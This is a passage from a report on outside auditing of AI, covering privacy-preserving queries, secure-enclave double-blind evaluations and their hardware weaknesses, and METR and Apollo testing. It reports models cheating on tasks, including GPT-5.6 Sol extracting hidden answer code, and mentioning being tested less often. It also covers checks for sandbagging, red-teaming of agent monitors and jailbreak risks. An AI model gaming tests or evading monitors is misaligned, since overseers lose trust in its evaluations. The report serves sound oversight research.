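Noise matters little at that scale. Even with b = 100, a count of 70,000 rows, or 0.1% of the total, would usually be off by less than half a percent. But someone who opened LinkedIn 30 times could account for 30 rows. Protecting all of that person's rows, not just one, would take 30 times as much noise or a cap on how many rows each person contributes.

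### What the researchers found

Four external researchers took part, according to *OpenMined*, the organisation's entry in a British government collection of AI assurance techniques. One gathered basic statistics from both platforms for the others to build on. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, a summary of the technical report, lists three analyses: how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries, how Dailymotion's algorithms treated suggestive videos, and how evenly each platform spread its recommendations.

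On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its content more evenly. The comparison is loose because the sites carry very different material and LinkedIn's data covered only the first post in each feed. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

None of these analyses concerned terrorist or extremist content, which was the reason for the initiative. The data would have been poorly suited to studying how algorithms affect people's exposure to it. Knott and colleagues had argued that measuring an algorithm's effect on people requires changing the algorithm for some of them, and a fixed log only records what one version did. They also noted that extremist posts are scarce in such data because platforms remove them.

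Knott and colleagues had urged companies not to wait for privacy software, since Twitter had done its own amplification study without it. The pilot partly supports their concern about waiting, because it tested a way of getting access but did not answer the question about radicalisation.

The pilot had some success as a test of access. Outsiders got answers from confidential data at two companies, and Beers and Toner credit the method with avoiding an extensive legal review. OpenMined says the method also spared the researchers legal liability, because they never saw the underlying data.

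The time the method saved is harder to judge, because neither OpenMined's summary nor Beers and Toner report how long the companies took to approve a request. The project was announced as lasting nine months, but its first phase ended on 11 November 2023, nearly fourteen months after the announcement. In its entry in the British collection, OpenMined warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without the organisation's help.

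The same entry concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. That conclusion is too strong for a pilot with four researchers and two willing companies. The technical report was not an independent assessment either, since two of its four authors are also credited on other OpenMined publications.

### After the first phase

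New Zealand handed the Call to a new non-governmental foundation in July 2024. In February 2025, OpenMined presented the algorithms project at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where it was one of 50 projects chosen from 770 submissions. According to Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), the participants hoped to expand the project into a global research network.

The initiative seems to have stopped there. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026), the foundation's chief executive, describes the Call's work, including a protocol for responding to attacks and a forthcoming benchmark of how AI systems handle potentially harmful conversations, but does not discuss the algorithms initiative.

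OpenMined says PySyft has also been used in Reddit's programme for external researchers and in projects with the US Census Bureau and the national statistics offices of Canada and Italy.

### Who chooses the questions

Dailymotion and LinkedIn could refuse any question. This manual approval leaves a company with much the same power that OpenMined criticises in ordinary APIs, where the company that builds the API decides which audits are possible. A company that sees each result before releasing it can also hold back embarrassing answers. The researcher would at least know that the company had refused, and could say so publicly.

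OpenMined's software can automatically approve some requests, such as queries that stay within their privacy budget. This saves time, but the company still sets the rules.

Beers and Toner, though enthusiastic about the technology, think the remedy has to be legal. They point to a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. Amnesty International's *Select Committee calls for online platform transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a New Zealand parliamentary committee recommended mandatory transparency for algorithms. A legal duty would also cover companies that never volunteered. Luczak-Roesch noted in 2022 that Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were outside the initiative.

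### What the researchers could miss

Noise makes small groups hard to study, and the people an algorithm pushes towards violent extremism may be a very small group. OpenMined maintains that researchers could still get accurate answers, which is surely right for totals over millions of rows. But to study 40 people, a researcher would have to use much of the privacy budget on one or two questions, leaving little for exploring the data to find out which questions to ask.

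Mock data can also mislead, because code that runs on invented values may still give a wrong answer on real ones. For example, a video log might record autoplayed views the same way as views people chose. A researcher browsing the real data might notice the problem from long runs of views at four in the morning, but one who receives only a total would not.

OpenMined's process includes a stage where the data owner and the auditor discuss the code, and the owner can explain quirks of the data. Knott and colleagues thought that outside researchers would need to talk to a company's engineers whatever software they used. So the method works best when the company's staff want the audit to succeed.

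The researchers also could not confirm that they had queried the real records. A company could delete awkward rows before loading the data, or invent the whole dataset. OpenMined acknowledges that its simplest setup requires the auditor to trust the company to be honest about what it offers for audit. The more elaborate of its five proposed setups add checks that would make faking an audit very difficult. More than a year after the pilot ended, Beers and Toner still described protections against deleted logs and swapped models as future work.

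### From user data to model weights

The method carries over most easily to the other data that AI developers hold. A chatbot's conversation logs are much like Dailymotion's records, and researchers could use them to measure how often the chatbot gives toxic answers to real users. Researchers could also study training data this way. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined on a demonstration in which outside evaluators could query a non-public training dataset.

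Parts of the method also work for weights. A researcher can write an experiment against a stand-in and send it to the real model, as NDIF's users already do. The empty model that NNsight loads on their computers serves the same purpose as mock data.

Manual approval would be much harder to sustain because researchers usually explore a model through many small experiments, each depending on the last. NDIF's European pilot received about 700 requests on its busiest day, which would have taken a reviewer 58 hours to read at five minutes each. A developer could approve certain kinds of experiment in advance, but would then need to be sure that no combination of them revealed the weights.

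Differential privacy is the technique that transfers least well from user data to model weights. It can hide what any one person did because the research concerns millions of people, and the results hardly depend on any one of them. When researchers study a model's internals, the weights are both the secret and the subject of the research.

In the toy network, a researcher could read two of the weights directly from the activations. If the host added noise with b = 1, the researcher could still recover both weights by repeating the query 100 times and averaging the results. Enough noise to prevent this would also hide the activations that the researcher wanted to study.

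Bau's idea of letting researchers download only their conclusions is more promising, and it doesn't require adding noise. A reviewer can approve a single percentage, such as the share of a model's lies that a detector catches, much more easily than a file of activations.

The pilot's researchers also had to show the companies their code, which did no harm when the question was about suggestive videos. But a government testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may be unable to show the developer some of its questions. OpenMined later turned to secure hardware to keep such questions hidden.

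## Testing a secret model with secret questions in secure hardware

When a government wants to keep its test questions secret and a developer wants to keep its weights secret, normally either the government must risk sending its questions to the developer's servers or the developer must risk sending its weights to the government. Questions about biological weapons are especially sensitive because they may point towards dangerous knowledge.

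Even an honest developer can leak test questions into its training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

The two sides can instead run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Two parties can therefore send their secrets to the same enclave without showing them to each other or to the cloud company.

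### How one test works

The chip protects the secrets by encrypting the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The chip also proves which software the enclave is running, a process called attestation. It signs a statement identifying the software, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. The statement identifies the software by its hash, a short number computed from the software file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

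Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a test of this kind as a protocol. In outline, it works like this:

1. Both sides inspect the code that will run in the enclave and work out its hash.
2. The enclave starts and creates two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key, pk, to encrypt a message, but only the secret key, sk, can decrypt it, and sk never leaves the enclave. The hardware signs a statement containing the code's hash and pk.
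3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expected. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. The developer uses pk to generate a fresh key, k, together with a locked copy of k that only sk can open. It encrypts the weights with k and sends them with the locked copy. The evaluator sends its questions in the same way, with a key of its own.
5. The enclave decrypts both secrets, runs the test and releases the agreed result, R. The hardware signs a second statement that ties R to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the test code.

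The first statement has to include pk. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could substitute its own key and read everything the two sides sent.

Both sides also need to know what the code will release, because a program could send out the weights disguised as a score. Releasing a single number is fairly safe. A score from 0 to 100 with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits, so an evaluator who hid pieces of them in the scores would need nearly 500 billion tests to get them all.

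Sometimes the code is secret too, because a developer's software for running a model can reveal how the model is built, and an evaluator's software can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side redact parts of its code. A checking tool would confirm that the redacted parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, and none that could send data out of the enclave.

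### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tried the method in 2024. They used a server in Microsoft's Azure cloud that had an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support secure enclaves, and an AMD processor with a protection system called SEV-SNP. PySyft, the software from the Christchurch Call pilot, handled the proposals and approvals.

The test used no real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential questions. They don't give the size of the GPT-2 model, but even the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up only about 3 GB at two bytes per parameter, so any version would have fitted easily into the H100's 80 GB of memory.

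The test worked from start to finish. The participants wrote code against mock versions of the model and data, approved it, and sent the stand-ins to the enclave, which returned the result to the researcher who requested it. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Approval would presumably take much longer if either side had something to lose.

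The pilot left out much of what a real test would need. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would usually want to hide it. The model ran on one GPU, while large models need many, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details. Participants also found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not reached its main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

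### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, wanted the public to be able to check the result as well. In their design, the enclave publishes the score and its signed statement in a public log. When someone later uses the model, a second enclave runs it only if its weights have the same hash as the audited ones. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit score, and the user could show this statement to a regulator.

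The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processor cores without a GPU. Compressing the model to four bits per weight allowed it to fit into the available memory. The test used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarisation and responses to toxic messages.

| Set-up | Tokens (pieces of text) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
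|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the four cores by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Doing without a GPU raised the cost far more, and in total the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's own figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with four cores outside an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

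Schnabl and colleagues propose that an enclave could compress a developer's model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The developer could then have the small version audited and offer the large one to the public. The rate of toxic answers was similar for both, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but MMLU accuracy was 7.5 points lower in the enclave. Some of that gap came from a shorter limit on the text the model could process. Still, a compressed model may lack a dangerous ability that the full one has, so evaluators should insist on the full model when testing for such abilities.

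### Larger models in 2026

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models, in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions on content harmful in Singapore.

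AVERI's test ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and Intel's protection system, TDX. The set-up released the model's answers rather than only a score, and AVERI decrypted them for its staff to grade. Ordinary customers also get the model's answers, so this didn't expose the weights any further. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead of such a set-up below 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. They report no scores, so the trial is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety.

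The trial also fell short of the design. Rewriting Google's proprietary code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all of the code. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system for comparison. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because Google, the developer from whom AVERI was hiding its questions, was also the cloud company that owned the machine. Google had also written some of the code that handled the questions. The guarantee holds only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against the customer. The enclave made an accidental leak much less likely, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat.

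Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight H200 GPUs. Its weights are open, so this was a test of speed and feasibility. The evaluators also used a tool from AISI to read the model's activations.

The available account of the trial, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), comes from Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in it. The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal operation and by 33.4% when the evaluators read activations. The GPU runs at nearly full speed in an enclave, but its messages to and from the main processor have to be encrypted. Software usually bundles the hundreds of instructions needed for each token into one command. The tool for reading activations doesn't work with bundled instructions, so the processor has to send them one at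 a time.

Reading activations adds a lot of time even without an enclave. In timings that appear to come from another model, a job took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the tool. Inside an enclave, it took 2.168 seconds with the tool, almost five times as long as the normal run. That delay would be hard to accept in a commercial service but is probably tolerable in an audit.

Hardware limits which models evaluators can test this way. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links, and describes the weights and prompts as protected throughout. Google's own AI chips, TPUs, did not support enclaves as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing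 for AI Workloads*. A developer that relies on chips without enclave support would have to get its model running on different hardware for the test.

### What the parties still have to trust

McCann-Sayles and Verma overstate what attestation does when they write that it lets an auditor and a developer agree on a computation "without having to trust each other". Trask, Messing and colleagues are more accurate in describing enclaves as close to a system that needs no trust.

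Both sides have to trust the chip maker, which vouches for every chip. If its certification keys leaked, or if it chose to cheat, a fake enclave could pass as a real one. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed to inspection. Trask, Messing and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter them to target one victim. This is less reassuring about a chip maker under pressure from its own government. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* describes a security review of enclaves on A3 machines, the type used in the Gemini trial. The basic protections worked as intended, but the reviewers found firmware that they could identify by its hash and whose source code was not available. Rival governments would also have to agree on whose chips to use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test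 on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to believe, but a flaw in any one system could then expose the secrets.

Attestation proves that the enclave is running the code both sides approved, but that code can also have flaws. Meta built an enclave system so that WhatsApp could process users' encrypted messages with AI without Meta being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that broke the system's privacy protections. Meta fixed them, but an AI developer and a government might not find every such flaw before their own test.

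Badly written code can also leak secrets through its pattern of memory use. In 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud operator could infer sensitive data from machines protected by Intel's TDX. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its programmers follow the company's security guidance. Code reviewers therefore also have to check for such leaks.

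A more serious weakness is that whoever holds the machine may be able to attack it. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* reports that they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protection systems using physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Some of these keys also undermined Nvidia's attestation, so an unprotected GPU could pass as a protected one. A developer or government fooled this way would send its secrets to a machine that its opponent could read.

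The makers do not promise to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of AI models, also excludes physical attacks and assumes that the H100 is trustworthy.

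The choice of host therefore matters a great deal. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the party that sets up the enclave gains no special power except the ability to turn it off. This is true only if that party cannot physically open the server, as when it rents a machine in someone else's data centre. A developer and a government that distrust each other would need to find a host they both accept or guard the machine jointly.

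The developer also has to trust the evaluator's test. If the score is bad, the developer can't see which questions the model failed or whether the evaluator graded the answers fairly. If the evaluator receives full answers from a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the developer can't tell whether the evaluator is running a test or collecting harmful instructions. Limiting the number of questions or releasing only a score would help, though releasing only a score would require a grading program inside the enclave.

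Finally, the evaluator has to know that the tested weights are the ones the public will use. The attestation proves only that a file with a certain hash was in the enclave, although McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. A developer could supply a safer model for the test and sell another. The final step of *Attestable Audits* would catch this, because users' enclaves would reject weights with a different hash. But the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves and arrange a new audit whenever it changed the weights. A matching hash also wouldn't cover the filters, tools and standing instructions that a developer adds around a model, unless the attestation included them.

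## Independent evaluators working with AI companies

In most outside testing of closed models, the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, and the developer provides API access and answers some questions about the model. This testing uses no enclave or privacy software. The developer mostly decides what the evaluator gets, and little besides contract law and reputation makes either side keep the agreement.

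### What METR and Apollo receive

METR, a research group, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. OpenAI or Anthropic took part in 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese open-weight models, which METR could evaluate without permission.

The partnerships deepened in 2025. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI gave evaluators much more access than usual to GPT-5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The report also describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about how it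 had trained and tested the model.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If OpenAI had withheld a better technique, METR would have underestimated the model's abilities.

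In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) still couldn't reliably measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. More access to the model would not have made the measurement reliable, because the tests were exploitable.

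Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, and also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. Apollo's findings make METR's harder to interpret, because the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Without the model's activations, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model noticed tests less often or just didn't write it down.

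METR has also tested models that companies were using internally. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes an unusually deep engagement in which two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR has published a separate report on a test of Anthropic's monitoring systems.

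### Who approves the report

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and leave its judgments about risk alone. METR says the review did not lead it to change the conclusions or tone of the GPT-5.6 Sol report. For the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato said METR had redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent OpenAI.

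OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR acknowledges this and warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The 2026 pilot had better terms, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

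METR has also reviewed and publicly criticized companies' risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the evidence. In another case, Anthropic gave METR non-public material to check its argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the argument.

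METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access, and they can stop inviting it.

### How much an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors at the lowest level largely rely on what the company tells them, while those at the highest should be able to detect a determined attempt to deceive them.

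| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors still assume | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its reasoning, control over some filters, a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, records of decisions, staff interviews | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
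| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Inspection of weights and hardware, tamper-evident records, unannounced visits | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought companies could already support AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

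METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits AAL-1 because it relied on statements that METR had not verified. The 2026 pilot gathered more information about the companies themselves, as AAL-2 requires, but AAL-2 involves more than model access and internal documents. Auditors at that level would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined was the one the company had deployed.

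The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still miss the main danger. For example, auditors might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected but not learn that its staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. Or the chatbot might have excellent safeguards but weights that are easy to steal, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

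Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo and AVERI, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits. The paper takes conflicts of interest seriously. It cites Enron, an energy company whose auditors failed to stop its accounting fraud, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

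### Programmes for other researchers

Researchers without such a partnership usually apply for credits to use a company's commercial API. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, compared six developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered free or subsidised use of their models to researchers who applied. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks.

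Companies also donated to a US government pilot that distributed computing resources to researchers. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic gave credits too, but researchers couldn't use them to study model safety.

Credits pay for more queries but don't provide a different kind of access. Many APIs allowed fine-tuning, and OpenAI returned some output probabilities. Researchers often couldn't get base models (versions from before safety training), families of related models, or the filters around a model. Most developers also gave too little information about which version a researcher was using, so others would struggle to repeat the study.

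Safety researchers could also lose their accounts, since testing a model's safeguards looks much like trying to misuse it. Harrington and Vermeulen cite evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several accounts of researchers testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and did not refund them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised legal protection for good-faith security research, and it was unclear whether any developer protected research on other safety problems.

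Since then, companies have introduced special permissions for cybersecurity researchers. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, which lets vetted security researchers use more permissive models. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from around June 2026, knew of no equivalent for people blocked by safeguards from studying AI research itself.

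Getting access informally seems to have become harder. Other commenters recalled that in 2023 researchers could get access to GPT-4's base model by messaging OpenAI, and one thought that access to any unreleased model might now need government approval. So the gains in access since 2024 have gone mainly to a few established evaluators and vetted security specialists.

### RUSI's map of the risks

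Companies often cite security as the reason for these limits. To examine the risks, RUSI held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies. Hurel and colleagues published the resulting framework in May 2026, with support from Google. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

The framework uses Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and adds some detail. At AL2, an evaluator might also get raw reasoning, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and selected activations. AL3 includes the weights and details of the computing infrastructure.

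Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. They also suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls, organised by risk rather than by access level. The table shows the kinds of access rated high and some of the controls.

| Risk | Access rated high | Suggested controls |
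|---|---|---|
| Theft: someone copies the model or trains an imitation on its answers | Reading internals (AL2–AL3) | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports, staff screening |
| Reconstruction: someone learns enough to build a similar model | Training data (AL2–AL3) | Interfaces limited to the agreed task, review of query patterns |
| Manipulation: someone alters the model or plants a hidden trigger | Changing internals (AL2–AL3) | None listed |
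| Jailbreak: someone gets past the safeguards | Queries (AL1–AL2), changing internals (AL2–AL3) | Isolated fine-tuning, time limits, agreed rules for disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | Reading internals and training data (AL2–AL3), test results (AL1–AL2) | Tools that detect data leaks, training, duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Computing infrastructure (AL2–AL3) | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity |
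| Access that outlasts the project | Changing internals and infrastructure (AL2–AL3), connected tools (AL1–AL2) | Automatic expiry, checks when a project ends |

Any of these could lead to weaponisation, in which someone uses the model to cause real harm. To guard against this, Hurel and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and requiring them to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

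They consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, so it is odd that they list no controls for it. Isolated fine-tuning, which they list as a control for jailbreaks, would partly cover it. If an evaluator changes only a separate copy, as NDIF's users do, the public model stays the same.

The ratings are expert judgments, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of the real incidents in the framework involved evaluators, but the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA did involve outside researchers. Meta gave approved researchers the model itself, and the weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network, which remote access would have avoided.

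The ratings also don't show how much risk an evaluator adds. Queries get a high risk rating for jailbreaks, but once a model is public, any customer can try to jailbreak it. The extra risk comes from what customers don't get, such as early access or a version with fewer safeguards. The framework concentrates on threats to the developer and its model, and doesn't address the risk that the developer will record the evaluator's secret test questions.

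Hurel and colleagues want everyone to use the same names for levels of access. Currently, RUSI places raw reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues count it as part of black-box access, so two people could describe METR's access to the same model differently.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Outsiders may fall further behind even if companies keep offering the same access. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argues that this delay will matter more as AI speeds up research.

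A three-month delay in access to new models would always put outsiders behind by the same proportion if AI's usefulness grew at a steady exponential rate, but the disadvantage grows if the growth rate rises. In a forecast the author cites, the best internal model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029 the figures are 84 times and 9 times, so the insiders' advantage has grown from 1.4-fold to more than ninefold. The numbers are speculative, and the author thinks they overstate the gap because outsiders often work in fields where AI helps less than it does with software.

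The essay gives five causes, starting with the one the author considers most serious. Companies may never release their best models, or may release them late. They may add safeguards that do not apply to their own staff. The models may cost too much or have strict usage limits. Outsiders may also be unable to fine-tune a model for their own work.

Much of the expected delay comes from security and competition, which the author expects will lead governments to slow releases. The author also expects more capable models to need more vetting. Fine-tuning can also reveal trade secrets or remove safeguards. Cost is another obstacle because newer models need more computing power, and companies have valuable uses of their own for it. The author is optimistic that donors could pay if companies charged outsiders no markup. This would help researchers with wealthy backers, but it wouldn't give anyone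 access to a model that a company refuses to share.

Several commenters had already run into problems with safeguards, which the author also expected to be a minor issue. One said cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another said Apollo did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Fable without its strict limits on AI research. A METR employee wrote that always working under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure AI research skills.

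Commenters also disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal what special access they have. Disclosure could attract hackers and prompt other groups to demand the same access, which might make companies less willing to grant it. But if evaluators don't disclose restrictions on their access, the public can't judge how much to rely on their tests.

One commenter thought that, for people who study models rather than use them to work faster, fine-tuning and access to internals matter more than having the newest model. The commenter also expected companies to want protection from their own employees too as models become more valuable, which would give them a reason to build safer ways of providing both. Interfaces that are safe for staff they don't fully trust would also make it easier to admit outsiders.

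## Contracts, courts and reputation as the basis of access

An interface can stop evaluators from copying a model's weights, but not from repeating what they learned. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the weights stayed with OpenAI, but METR saw the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a confidential questionnaire. To keep testers from sharing this information with others, such as a rival company, OpenAI relied on a signed agreement, courts that could enforce it, and METR's desire to be given access again.

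The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend show the same division. The developer alone is responsible for every technical control, such as secure enclaves and expiring passwords, while the developer and evaluator share responsibility for every contractual one, since a clause only works if the evaluator keeps to it.

### What the agreements contain

Developers rarely publish their agreements with evaluators, but evaluators have described some of the terms. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement.

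METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how much work it takes to keep a promise of confidentiality. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries shown on the screen outside a meeting room or bets on public prediction markets. Staff shouldn't even confirm that METR has no access to a model, because that narrows down which models it can access.

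Another rule is "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info". Staff may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official publications, they should avoid sweeping judgments, such as saying that no company is close to a certain ability. The rule prevents careless remarks from revealing secrets, but it also keeps some of the best-informed outsiders from speaking freely about the companies they study.

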